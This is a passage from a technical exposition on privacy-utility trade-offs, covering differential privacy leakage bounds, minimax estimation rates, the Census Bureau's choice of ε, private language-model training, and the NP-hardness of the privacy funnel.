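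Alvim and colleagues translate ε into an attacker's chance of guessing a secret in one try. Their measure, min-entropy leakage, is the logarithm of the factor by which a release raises that chance. Suppose a database holds one of v possible values for each of u people. If a mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy, its leakage about the whole database is at most

u × log₂[v·e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε)] bits,

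whatever the attacker believed beforehand. Randomised response applied separately to every person reaches this limit when all databases are equally likely. With 100 people, one bit each and ε = 1, the limit is 55 bits. The chance of guessing the entire database can then rise from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁴⁵, which is still negligible.

Alvim and colleagues also bound the leakage about one person when the attacker knows everyone else's data. The limit is log₂ e^ε, or 1.44 bits at ε = 1, so the chance of guessing the person's value rises at most 2.72-fold. Applying their first formula to a database of one person gives a tighter limit, because all possible values of one row are neighbours. At ε = 1, the chance of guessing a single bit rises by a factor of at most 1.46, from 50% to 73%, and for ten equally likely values the factor is at most 2.32. The log₂ e^ε limit is close to the tighter one only when the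 number of possible values is much larger than e^ε.

A bound on mutual information does not imply a bound on ε. The mechanism that publishes a secret once in a thousand times leaks only 0.02 bits of mutual information, but it is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε, because it never publishes a wrong value. Alvim and colleagues make the same point about min-entropy leakage, which can be arbitrarily close to zero if disclosure is rare enough.

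### Minimax bounds

The trade-off curve U(ε) assumes a known data distribution, but a statistician collecting private reports is usually trying to estimate that distribution. The natural counterpart is then the **minimax risk**, the smallest worst-case expected error that any choice of mechanism and estimator can achieve at a given ε, where the worst case is taken over some class of distributions. Plotted against ε, the minimax risk is a trade-off curve for someone who knows only the class.

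Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, derive privacy-utility trade-off curves for local privacy. Their lower bounds rest on the fact that noise makes distributions harder to tell apart. In the inequality they use, n private reports count as at most 4ε²n unprotected ones for ε up to about 0.66.

The argument for a mean takes four steps. Let each person's value be −1 or 1.

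1. Choose two distributions with means δ and −δ. The total variation distance between them is δ.
2. An estimator with an error well below δ under both distributions could tell them apart.
3. The private reports limit how well anyone can do this. The resulting bound on the mean squared error is (δ²/2) × (1 − 2εδ√n).
4. Setting δ = 1/(4ε√n) makes the bound 1/(64nε²).

Randomised response, corrected for its false answers, has a mean squared error of at most [(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)]²/n, which is about 4/(nε²) for small ε. This upper bound and the theorem's lower bound are both of order 1/(nε²), so halving ε requires about four times as many people for the same accuracy. But their constants are far apart. At ε = 0.5 the lower bound is 0.06/n and the upper bound is 16.7/n, so the theorem establishes how the error scales but is little help in planning a survey.

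Privacy increases the error more when the data have no fixed range. If the statistician knows only that the average squared value is at most 1, the best possible mean squared error is of order 1/√(nε²), compared with 1/n without privacy. Halving the typical error then takes sixteen times as many people instead of four. The noise must be large enough to hide the largest value a person might have, and cutting off large values to reduce the noise introduces a bias.

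Privacy also adds more error when many quantities are estimated together. Duchi and Rogers (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity*, find that the error in estimating the mean of d numbers per person is of order d²/(n × min(ε, ε²)) at every level of privacy, compared with d/n without privacy. The error also depends on the mechanism. When Duchi and colleagues estimated rates of drug use from private reports, their optimal mechanism had about a fifth of the mean squared error of Laplace noise.

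Federated learning lies between local and central privacy. Several clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model by sending updates instead of their data. Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, require each client to protect its records even from the server that combines the updates. They use Gaussian differential privacy, under which telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions of variance 1 whose means differ by μ. For m clients with N records between them and a model with d parameters, the least possible mean squared error is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

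d/N + md²/(N²μ²).

The first term is the ordinary sampling error and the second is the error added by privacy. If every client holds one record, m = N and the second term becomes d²/(Nμ²), which matches the local rate. With a single client it is N times smaller. Ignoring logarithms, the privacy term is larger than the sampling term when each client holds fewer than about d/μ² records. Auddy and colleagues prove that three training methods come within logarithmic factors of the bound, while the common method of averaging models that clients train separately does not when there are many small clients.

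Minimax risk is still an average over samples, so it can hide rare large errors. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the squared error that a procedure can guarantee not to exceed with probability 1 − δ. For the mean of normally distributed data, this error is at least of order log(1/δ)/n, multiplied by a factor for the privacy noise. However, the paper's privacy constraint limits mutual information, which is also an average.

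### Who chooses ε?

None of these results establishes which value of ε to use. Abowd, who worked at the US Census Bureau, and Schmutte treat choosing ε as an economic problem. The bureau published more than 7.7 billion statistics about 309 million people from the 2010 census, around 25 per person, and with enough exact statistics an attacker can reconstruct the underlying records. In 2017 the bureau announced that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census.

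In Abowd and Schmutte's account, an agency uses up privacy to produce accuracy. The production frontier shows the greatest accuracy its method can deliver at each ε. The agency should choose the point where the accuracy gained from a little more privacy loss equals the accuracy society would demand for accepting that loss. Both ε and accuracy are public goods because everyone gets the same guarantee and the same statistics. The calculation therefore adds up everyone's preferences.

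Their main example is US federal funding for disadvantaged pupils. A formula allocates the money using the number of eligible children in each of L school districts. If the agency adds Laplace noise to every count, the total squared error is 2L/ε². Let K be the total harm to the public from one more unit of ε, and B the total harm from one more unit of squared error. The agency then minimises

Kε + 2BL/ε²,

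and the best choice is ε = (4BL/K)^(1/3). Because of the cube root, a society that cares eight times as much about privacy should only halve ε. The typical error in a district's count is about 1.4 pupils at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1, which matters much more to a district with 50 eligible pupils than to one with 5,000.

The calculation is the kind of weighted sum that Li and Li objected to, and it depends on two numbers, K and B, that nobody has measured well. Abowd and Schmutte call for better evidence on what people would give up for privacy and for accuracy. They present the theory as a guide to what agencies should do, and say that legal, economic and political considerations govern the choice in practice.

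The assumption that harm grows in proportion to ε is also questionable. Abowd and Schmutte derive it from a worst-case harm proportional to e^ε − 1, which is close to ε only when ε is small; at ε = 5, it is about 147.

### The measured cost for a language model

Developers who train language models privately often choose values of ε well above 1. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent. At each step it calculates how every training example would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together, and adds normal noise before updating the model. The guarantee has a second parameter, δ, which allows the probability of an event to exceed the usual limit by a tiny amount:

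P(Z in B | w) ≤ e^ε P(Z in B | w′) + δ.

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) at Google trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch with differential privacy, using ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They compared its accuracy with that of Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and of the older GPT-2.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B (ε = 2) | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
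|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. The gap is largest in relative terms on TriviaQA, perhaps because limiting the influence of each passage makes it harder to learn facts that appear in only a few. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) finds a similar loss in text that the models generate. On science topics, the average factual accuracy score was 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Not all of this difference is due to privacy, since VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data and older design.

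In return, Sinha and colleagues detected no memorisation when they prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of about a million training passages. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some of its training text in the same kind of test.

The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. Some documents could appear in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence. For text that appears in seven sequences, the effective ε is 14, which allows a likelihood ratio of over a million.

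Attacks can nevertheless recover much less than such a guarantee permits. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters on text containing email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. Without protection, attacks on two of the models recovered at least half of the items that appeared ten times. Shrinking large changes without adding noise raised the number of repetitions needed to 20 for one model and 50 for the other. With private training at ε = 5, the attacks they tried recovered no items from any of the four models, even after 50 repetitions, where the effective ε is 250 and the formal guarantee is practically empty.

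## Computing the best mechanism, and why it can be intractable

How hard it is to find the best mechanism depends on how the holder measures leakage and utility loss. If leakage is measured by mutual information and utility loss by average distortion, the problem is convex, as shown earlier, and standard software can solve it. Several other pairs of measures give linear programs. But if utility is also measured by mutual information, the problem becomes NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every large case in practical time.

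### Alternating minimisation

A simple method for the convex case comes from data compression. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972, finds points on the rate-distortion curve by putting a price λ on distortion and minimising

I(Y;Z) + λE[d(Y,Z)].

Here I(Y;Z) is the average divergence from P(Z|y) to the overall distribution of Z. Putting any other distribution Q in place of the overall one can only raise this average. The algorithm therefore treats Q as a second unknown and alternates between two steps, using natural logarithms:

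1. Keep the mechanism fixed and set Q(z) = Σ P(y)P(z|y).
2. Keep Q fixed and make P(z|y) proportional to Q(z)e^(−λd(y,z)).

Each step finds the exact minimum over one of the two unknowns, so the total never rises.

When the private data S differ from Y, the second step no longer has a formula, because P(z|s) mixes the rows of the mechanism for different values of Y. An update of the current mechanism does the same job. It makes the new P(z|y) proportional to

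P(z|y) × exp[−λd(y,z) − Σ P(s|y) log r(s,z)],

where the sum runs over s, and r(s,z) is again the factor by which release z multiplies the probability of s. A release loses probability if it misrepresents y, or if it points towards the private values that usually go with y. When S and Y are the same variable, the update reduces to the two steps above.

If the first mechanism gives k possible releases equal probability, then after t rounds the total I(S;Z) + λE[d(Y,Z)] is within (ln k)/t nats of its minimum. This guarantee holds because leakage is convex and rises above its tangent by at most the average divergence between the new and old rows of the mechanism. The first mechanism must give every release a positive probability, because each round multiplies the old probabilities and so leaves a zero at zero.

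In the correlated-bits example, Y equals S with probability 0.9 and the mechanism sees only Y. Suppose the penalty for each wrong report is 1.17 nats. If the mechanism starts as pure noise, the first four rounds reduce the error rate from 50% to 24%, 16%, 14% and 13%. The error rate settles at 11%, where the leakage is 0.30 bits. A data holder who has a leakage bound instead of a set penalty tries different penalties until the leakage meets the bound.

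Although the problem is convex, it can still be very large. Twenty yes-or-no ratings have about a million possible combinations, so a mechanism with as many possible releases is a table with about a trillion entries.

### When a linear program is enough

A linear program has a linear objective and linear constraints. Average distortion is already linear in the mechanism. So is a pointwise limit, under which no release may multiply the probability of any private value by more than c:

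P(z|s) ≤ c·P(z) for every s and z.

Total variation leakage contains absolute values, which can be handled linearly because |x| ≤ t is equivalent to the two linear conditions x ≤ t and −x ≤ t. With n values of Y, m private values and k releases, the program has nk + mk unknowns.

If the holder instead wants to maximise I(Y;Z), the objective is no longer linear. In *Optimal Utility-Privacy Trade-off with Total Variation Distance as a Privacy Measure*, Rassouli and Gündüz (2018) still reduce the problem to a linear program by choosing the beliefs that releases produce rather than the entries of the mechanism.

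Suppose Y is 1 with probability p, and some release raises this probability to q. Split that release into two, one that makes the recipient certain that Y is 1 and one that leaves the probability at p, in proportions that average to q. Total variation leakage stays the same, because it grows in proportion to |q − p|. The recipient's average uncertainty about Y falls, because entropy is concave. Treating every release in this way leaves only "1", "0" and a blank, so the best mechanism publishes either Y or nothing. With a leakage bound of ε, it discloses

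I(Y;Z) = H(Y) × ε/T(S;Y),

where T(S;Y) is the total variation leakage from always publishing Y. If ε is at least T(S;Y), the mechanism can disclose all of H(Y).

In the film example, T(S;Y) is 0.3. With a bound of 0.15, the app publishes the true rating half the time and a blank otherwise, which discloses 0.5 bits about the rating. The two-coin rule has the same total variation leakage but discloses only 0.19 bits. A service that guesses whenever it receives a blank is wrong a quarter of the time, the same as under the two-coin rule. Measured by mutual information, however, the new rule leaks more, at 0.14 bits compared with 0.07.

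When Y has n values, a belief about Y is a point in an (n − 1)-dimensional region. The equations P(s|z) = P(s) cut this region into pieces, and total variation distance is linear within each piece. By the splitting argument, we can therefore place every release at a corner of some piece and use a linear program to choose how often to use each corner. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that mean squared error and error probability also lead to linear programs.

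But there can be very many corners. Each corner lies where n − 1 of m + n boundaries meet, so with n = 20 values of Y and m = 5 private values, there can be up to 177,100 corners. With n = 50 and m = 10, the upper limit is over 300 billion.

Total variation has an advantage besides linearity. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that, when leakage is measured this way, a release made from Y alone never reveals more about S than about Y. A holder who cannot model S can therefore limit leakage about Y instead, with some loss of utility. Among the L^p distances, which include Euclidean distance, only the one total variation is based on has this property.

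### Different limits for different releases

A clinic might sort patients into "healthy", "low risk", "high risk" and "critical", and allow the first two labels to reveal more about a diagnosis than the last two. In *Privacy-Utility Trade-offs Under Multi-Level Point-Wise Leakage Constraints*, Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026) give each release z_i its own leakage limit ε_i and maximise I(Y;Z) under these limits. The limits are numbered from largest to smallest.

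When all the limits are small, each release changes beliefs only slightly. Divergence is then close to half a weighted squared distance:

D(P(Y|z)‖P(Y)) ≈ ½ Σ [P(y|z) − P(y)]²/P(y), in nats.

The first result in the paper assumes that the table P(S|Y) is an invertible matrix, so that every change in belief about S corresponds to exactly one change in belief about Y. Let the limit on release z_i be that the chi-squared distance from P(S) to P(S|z_i) is at most ε_i². The greatest possible I(Y;Z) is then approximately

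½ε₁ε₂σ² nats.

Here σ is the largest factor by which a change in belief about S grows when translated into a change in belief about Y. It is the largest singular value of a matrix built from P(S|Y), P(S) and P(Y). The best releases all move beliefs along the line where the growth factor is σ.

Two releases are enough. Let v be the distance that a release moves beliefs along this line, with a minus sign for moves in the opposite direction to the first release. Only the first release can move further than ε₂, so every v lies between −ε₂ and ε₁. It follows that (ε₁ − v)(v + ε₂) ≥ 0, or

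v² ≤ ε₁ε₂ + (ε₁ − ε₂)v.

The updated beliefs must average to the original ones, so v averages zero and the last term disappears. The average of v² is therefore at most ε₁ε₂. Two releases reach this maximum if the first occurs with probability ε₂/(ε₁ + ε₂) and moves beliefs by ε₁, and the second occurs the rest of the time and moves them by ε₂ in the opposite direction.

With limits of 0.2 and 0.1 in the film example, one release appears a third of the time and raises the probability of one party to 60%, while the other lowers it to 45%. The approximation gives a disclosure of 0.040 bits about the film, and the exact figure is 0.041.

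The objective counts bits of information regardless of what they are about, and any label whose limit is below the second-largest limit gets probability zero. This is awkward for the clinic, because the best report never contains "high risk" or "critical".

The second result allows Y to have more values than S, so some changes in belief about Y don't change beliefs about S. Zamani and colleagues give an example in which S has two values, and Y has four with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. S takes its first value with a probability of 30%, 80%, 50% or 40%, depending on Y, and 46.25% overall. One release could narrow Y to its first two values, with probabilities of 67.5% and 32.5%. The probability that S takes its first value would still be 0.675 × 30% + 0.325 × 80% = 46.25%.

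The limits now apply to the sum of absolute changes in the probabilities of S. For each release, the best posterior distribution of Y is a corner of the region that its limit allows. Approximating the entropy as linear near these corners turns the problem into a linear program. With limits of 0.01 for three releases and zero for the fourth, the best mechanism discloses about 0.93 of the 1.75 bits in Y. Setting all four limits to zero still allows 0.92 bits, so permitting this leakage adds very little disclosure.

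Each linear program covers only one assignment of corners to releases. In the example, each of the four releases has four possible corners, which gives 256 combinations. Zamani and colleagues check them all and find that most are infeasible. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of releases, so checking them all may be intractable even if each linear program can be solved quickly.

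### The privacy funnel and the information bottleneck

The **privacy funnel** measures both leakage and utility by mutual information:

minimise I(S;Z) subject to I(Y;Z) ≥ r.

The mechanism sees only Y, so Z depends on S only through Y. The number r is the required disclosure. The **information bottleneck**, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, reverses both aims:

maximise I(S;Z) subject to I(Y;Z) ≤ R.

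In the bottleneck, S is the information worth keeping and Y is the bulky data that contain it. For example, Y might be a document, S its topic, and Z a short summary that preserves the topic.

*Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) plots I(Y;Z) against I(S;Z) for every mechanism. The points fill a convex region, with the bottleneck curve as its upper edge and the funnel curve as its lower edge. In the film example, the two-coin rule discloses 0.189 bits and leaks 0.066, which puts it on the upper edge, so no rule with the same disclosure leaks more about the viewer's party. Publishing the true rating 18.9% of the time and nothing otherwise discloses the same amount but leaks only 0.053 bits, which is on the lower edge. Reversing answers at random is therefore the worst rule for a given disclosure, even though it is the best for a given error rate.

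The funnel's feasible set is not convex because, as in the earlier film example, using a hidden coin toss to choose between two informative mechanisms can disclose nothing. The funnel curve is still convex, as Datta, Hirche and Winter (2018) note in *Convexity and Operational Interpretation of the Quantum Information Bottleneck Function*. If the release includes the result of the toss, its disclosure and leakage are each the average of the two mechanisms' values. The difficulty is in finding mechanisms on the curve.

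Asoodeh and Calmon describe the search geometrically. Give the holder a credit β for each bit disclosed, so that the problem is to minimise I(S;Z) − βI(Y;Z). For any belief Q about Y, let

F(Q) = H(S) − βH(Y),

with both entropies calculated under Q. A mechanism splits the original belief P(Y) into several beliefs that average to it, and the best mechanism makes the average of F as large as possible. This maximum is the height, at P(Y), of the lowest concave surface that lies on or above F everywhere.

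If Y is binary, F is a curve and the surface is easy to draw. If Y has ten values, the beliefs fill a nine-dimensional space, and a grid with 100 points in each direction has 10¹⁸ points. When Y has n values, the funnel may also need n + 1 different releases, but Asoodeh and Calmon prove that the bottleneck never needs more than n.

### Merging values greedily

The standard alternating algorithm for the bottleneck looks for a mechanism at which small changes no longer affect a weighted sum of the two informations. Such a point may be a minimum, which solves the bottleneck, or a maximum, which solves the funnel, but nothing guarantees that the algorithm reaches either. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* therefore proposes a greedy algorithm:

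1. Start by publishing Y itself.
2. List the pairs of releases whose merger would keep I(Y;Z) at r or above.
3. Merge the pair that lowers I(S;Z) the most, then return to step 2, stopping when no pair qualifies.

If the two releases have probabilities p₁ and p₂, merging them lowers the leakage by

(p₁ + p₂)H(S|merged) − p₁H(S|first) − p₂H(S|second).

The formula doesn't depend on the other releases, so each comparison takes little computation. The algorithm tends to merge groups with different private values, while the corresponding algorithm for the bottleneck tends to merge similar groups.

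The final rule uses no randomness, so it can leak more information than necessary. For a single film rating with r = 0.5, merging the two answers would leave no information, so the algorithm publishes the rating and leaks 0.278 bits. Publishing the rating at random half the time also meets the requirement and leaks 0.139 bits.

An early merger can also block a better one. Suppose Y is a viewer's favourite among four equally popular programmes, and the release must disclose 1 bit. Fans of the first programme all support party A, and fans of the second all support party B. Fans of the third and fans of the fourth have the same split, with 80% supporting party C, 10% party A and 10% party B.

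The algorithm first merges programmes one and two, because this lowers the leakage by 0.50 bits and the next-best merger lowers it by only 0.38. It must then merge three and four, which does not lower the leakage further because their audiences are alike. The final leakage is 0.61 bits. Merging one with three and two with four would also disclose 1 bit, but would leak only 0.35 bits.

*From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* tests the algorithm on 1994 US census data, with age and income as the private data and age, gender and education as the useful data. A second greedy algorithm looks for rules with high leakage at the same disclosure, and the gap between the two results indicates how much more a careless design could leak. The gap doesn't show how close the first algorithm came to the optimum, since there may be better rules that neither algorithm finds.

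### Why the funnel is NP-hard

Some non-convex problems have fast algorithms, so lack of convexity does not by itself make a problem hard. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) proves that both problems are NP-hard. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most some fixed power of the input length. If any NP-hard problem had a polynomial-time algorithm, so would every problem whose solutions are quick to check. This would mean that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

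Bruno and Vaccaro prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some mechanism discloses at least r bits about Y and leaks at most a given amount about S. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the least leakage to within 1/(4n²) bits for every input, where n is the number of values of Y.

The Lagrangian form, which minimises I(S;Z) − βI(Y;Z), is NP-hard for every fixed rational β between 0 and 1. At β = ½, for example, approximating the minimum to within 1/(8n²) is also hard. If β is 1 or more, publishing Y is optimal, because disclosing one more bit about Y increases I(S;Z) by at most one bit and βI(Y;Z) by at least one.

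The proof converts a known NP-hard problem, CLIQUE, into a privacy funnel. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by edges, and a clique is a group of points that are all joined to each other. CLIQUE asks whether a graph contains a clique of k points. The conversion starts from a graph with N edges, for k of at least 4:

1. For each edge, add k − 3 new points and join them to each other and to both ends of the edge. This makes a clique of k − 1 points. The edges of the enlarged graph divide into N of these small cliques, and no new clique of k points appears.
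2. Let Y be a randomly chosen edge of the enlarged graph, with a direction. It has n = N(k − 1)(k − 2) possible values.
3. Construct S so that it either identifies Y or narrows it down to two edges that do not belong to a common clique.

Suppose the recipient learns from a release Z that Y lies in a particular clique. At most one of the two edges that S allows can lie in that clique, so S and Z together determine Y. This is the condition for equality in I(S;Z) ≥ I(Y;Z) − H(Y|S), the inequality used earlier for Liu and Wang's problem. Releases that identify a clique therefore leak as little about S as possible for the amount they disclose about Y.

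Naming the small clique that contains Y discloses log N bits. If the original graph has a clique of k points, the mechanism can sometimes name that larger clique instead. Doing so reveals less about Y, so the disclosure can fall below log N by more than 3/(4n) bits while the leakage stays at its lower limit. If the graph has no clique of k points, every mechanism that discloses less than log N bits leaks more than the lower limit.

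Bruno and Vaccaro set r slightly below log N. The least leakage at this r differs by at least 5/(8n²) bits depending on whether the clique exists, so an algorithm accurate to within 1/(4n²) bits would reveal whether it does. With k = 4 and six original edges, Y has 36 values and the guaranteed difference is about 0.0005 bits.

They use related constructions for the information bottleneck. Unless P = NP, for every fixed α > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an additive error of order 1/n^(1+α) for that problem.

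### What can still be computed

Few data holders need the accuracy that Bruno and Vaccaro rule out. If Y has n = 1,000 values, an error of 1/(4n²) is a quarter of a millionth of a bit. Bruno and Vaccaro leave open whether errors of order 1/n, or a constant error such as 0.01 bits, are also hard to achieve. If they are not, there could be a fast algorithm that is accurate enough in practice, but nobody has yet proved that one exists.

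The theorem concerns worst-case inputs as n grows, and real data may not resemble graphs built to encode CLIQUE. The construction also gives S more than n²/2 values, so the theorem does not settle the case of a private attribute with two values, such as party. The result also does not apply to average distortion. If the holder can describe the recipient's needs by a distortion d(y,z), the problem is again convex, or a linear program for suitable leakage measures. Other work assumes a weaker adversary, which changes the problem.

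Some funnels have exact formulas. Asoodeh and Calmon give or derive the following, with r no greater than H(Y) and logarithms to base 2.

| Relation between S and Y | Least leakage at disclosure r |
|---|---|
| Y is a function of S | r |
| S is a copy of Y that is blank with probability δ | (1 − δ)r |
| Y is a copy of S that is blank with probability δ | r − h(δ), or 0 if that is negative |
| S and Y are fair bits that differ with probability δ | (1 − h(δ))r |
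| S and Y are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and the mechanism may only add normal noise to Y | ½ log(1/[1 − ρ²(1 − 2^(−2r))]) |

When S is a partly blank copy of Y, all mechanisms with the same disclosure leak the same amount, so there is nothing to optimise. When Y is a partly blank copy of S, the holder can reveal whether the entry is blank without revealing anything about S, which accounts for the first h(δ) bits. The formula for normal variables is optimal only among mechanisms that add normal noise, and another kind might leak less. If leakage must be exactly zero, the funnel becomes a linear program over corners, as in the example with four values of Y.

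The funnel also has a simple formula for long sequences of independent records. Datta and colleagues show that if one mechanism processes the whole sequence, the least leakage per record approaches r − H(Y|S), or zero if that is negative. The mechanism uses a random hash function to turn the sequence into a shorter string of bits.

For film ratings, H(Y|S) is 0.722 bits. A hash of many viewers' ratings can therefore disclose almost 0.722 bits per viewer with hardly any leakage about their parties, while a separate release for each viewer would leak 0.20 bits to disclose as much. But a streaming service could learn almost nothing about any single viewer's rating from the hash, so it would be useless for recommendations.

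## When privacy loss and utility loss cannot both be zero

If S and Y are independent, a data holder can publish Y and lose neither privacy nor utility. When they are correlated, it is tempting to conclude that something has to give. Several published theorems, including the no-free-lunch theorem for federated learning, put this as a lower bound: for positive weights a and b, every mechanism satisfies

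a × leakage + b × utility loss ≥ c,

with a constant c above zero. Whether such a constant exists depends on a simple condition, and correlation between S and Y is not enough to meet it.

### The general condition

Suppose W has n possible values and the release has k. A mechanism is a table of nk probabilities in which every row adds to 1. The set of these tables is bounded, because every entry lies between 0 and 1. It is also closed, meaning that the limit of any convergent sequence of these tables is also a valid table. Because the set is closed and bounded, it is **compact**, and a continuous function on a compact set always reaches its minimum.

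So if leakage and utility loss both vary continuously with the entries of the table, some mechanism minimises their weighted sum. Let c be this minimum. Neither loss can be negative and both weights are positive, so c is positive exactly when no single mechanism makes both losses zero. Equivalently, U(0), the least utility loss at zero leakage on the trade-off curve, is positive.

Fixing the number of possible releases does not worsen the achievable trade-off for the usual measures. *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues, 2015) shows that when mutual information measures both leakage and utility, a mechanism whose only input is Y needs at most one more possible release than Y has values.

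The argument does not show how large c is. For the film rating, where Y matches the viewer's party 80% of the time, let the total be the leakage in bits plus the error rate. If the app has access only to Y, the smallest total is 0.27, at an error rate of about 7%, but finding it requires the full trade-off curve.

Compactness and continuity matter because, without them, every mechanism can have a positive total while the totals come arbitrarily close to zero. To see why continuity matters, suppose a service will collect so many reports that it can estimate a film's popularity as long as each report carries some information. Its utility loss is then 0 for an informative report and 1 for pure noise. An app that reverses answers with probability 0.499 has no utility loss and leaks about a millionth of a bit. As the probability approaches ½, the leakage approaches zero and the utility loss stays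 at 0, but at exactly ½ the utility loss jumps to 1. Every mechanism therefore has a positive total, but no positive c is a lower bound for all of them.

Unlimited block lengths cause the same problem. Suppose the service wants 0.7 bits of information per viewer, and its utility loss is any shortfall from that amount. The hash that Datta and colleagues describe can disclose this much with leakage that shrinks towards zero as the block grows. For any fixed number of viewers, a release with zero leakage discloses nothing, so the minimum is positive. But the constant c shrinks to zero as the number of viewers grows, so no single c covers all block lengths.

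### A bound for log-loss

When utility loss is H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about Y that the release leaves, a short calculation gives the constant explicitly:

I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;Y,Z) = I(S;Z) + I(S;Y|Z) ≤ I(S;Z) + H(Y|Z).

The first inequality holds because seeing Z as well as Y cannot reduce the information about S. The equality splits that information into what Z reveals and what Y would add afterwards. What Y would add cannot exceed the uncertainty about Y that remains, which gives the last step. Whatever Y reveals about a viewer's party must therefore either come out in the release or stay hidden along with part of Y. It follows that

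a·I(S;Z) + b·H(Y|Z) ≥ min(a,b)·I(S;Y).

The bound I(S;Z) + H(Y|Z) ≥ I(S;Y) holds whatever the mechanism takes as input. If the input is only Y, the bound is a rearrangement of the inequality that Bruno and Vaccaro used in their hardness proof. By their equality condition, the two sides are then equal exactly when S and Z together determine Y.

For the film rating, I(S;Y) is 0.278 bits, so the bound is 0.278 both for equal weights of 1 and for a = 4, b = 1.

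| Release | Leakage | Remaining uncertainty about Y | Total, a = b = 1 | Total, a = 4, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rating | 0.278 | 0 | 0.278 | 1.11 |
| True rating half the time, otherwise a blank | 0.139 | 0.5 | 0.639 | 1.06 |
| Two-coin rule | 0.066 | 0.811 | 0.877 | 1.08 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, publishing the true rating meets the bound exactly. This holds for every S and Y, because publishing Y leaks I(S;Y) and leaves no uncertainty about Y. The bound shows that privacy and utility conflict, but it does not help in choosing a mechanism, because publishing the data unprotected always minimises the equal-weight total, however sensitive S is.

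More than one mechanism may minimise the sum of leakage and utility loss. Suppose Y consists of two independent fair bits, the first of which is S. Publishing both bits leaks 1 bit about S with no utility loss, while publishing only the second leaks nothing about S but has a utility loss of 1 bit. The sum is 1 bit in both cases, so minimising it does not distinguish revealing S completely from keeping it perfectly private.

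Publishing Y also meets the bound whenever a is less than b. When a is greater than b, so that privacy has the larger weight, the bound can be far below the true minimum. In the last column of the table, publishing nothing is the best the app can do from Y alone, and its total of 1 is 3.6 times the bound. Meeting the bound in this case would require a release that leaks nothing and leaves only I(S;Y) bits of uncertainty about Y. Finding the true minimum when a is greater than b is the weighted form of the privacy funnel problem, which is NP-hard in general.

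### Correlation that does no harm

Suppose viewers give a political documentary a rating Y of 0 (disliked it), 1 (indifferent) or 2 (liked it), and that each rating is equally common. Let S be 1 for members of one party and 0 for everyone else. Party members make up 20% of the viewers who disliked the documentary, 50% of the indifferent and 80% of those who liked it. The rating is therefore informative about party membership, with I(S;Y) equal to 0.185 bits.

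The app could instead publish only whether the viewer was indifferent. Indifferent viewers split evenly between the parties, and so do the others, because 20% and 80% average to 50%. The release is therefore independent of party and leaks nothing about it by any measure, but it still discloses h(1/3) = 0.918 of the 1.585 bits in the rating.

If the service wanted the exact rating, its utility loss is the 0.667 bits of uncertainty that remain, well above the log-loss bound's minimum of 0.185. If it only wanted to know whether people had strong feelings about the film, the privacy and utility losses are both zero, and so is c. The bound still holds if we apply it to the question the service asked, since the answer to that question carries no information about party.

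This example shows that correlation between S and Y does not by itself guarantee a positive constant. A valid theorem also needs an assumption about the utility loss that rules out such cases.

The example relies on an exact balance. If 51% of indifferent viewers belonged to the first party, the same release would leak about 0.00006 bits. The app could restore perfect privacy by reporting 2.2% of the viewers who disliked the film as indifferent. The release would then disclose 0.87 bits.

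### Perfect privacy from the useful data alone

When can a mechanism that sees only Y publish something useful at zero leakage? Each value y comes with a list of probabilities P(s|y), one for each private value. A release z leaves beliefs about S unchanged if

Σ P(s|y) × [P(y|z) − P(y)] = 0 for every s,

where the sum runs over y. If the release tells the recipient anything about Y, the expression in square brackets is not zero for every y. There must then be numbers v(y), not all zero, for which Σ v(y)P(s|y) = 0 for every s. In other words, the lists are **linearly dependent**.

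Linear dependence is also sufficient. Because each list adds up to 1, the numbers v(y) add up to 0, so for a small enough t, both P(y) + t·v(y) and P(y) − t·v(y) are valid probability distributions. A mechanism with two equally likely releases can produce exactly these two beliefs about Y, and neither changes the belief about S. For the documentary, v is (1, −2, 1), since 0.2 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.

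Asoodeh and colleagues conclude that if Y has more values than S, the lists are always linearly dependent, so some useful release leaks nothing about S. They also conclude that if Y has only two values, no such release exists unless S and Y are independent, because two lists that each add up to 1 are proportional only when they are identical. The film app, which sees a single yes-or-no rating, must therefore either leak something or publish noise.

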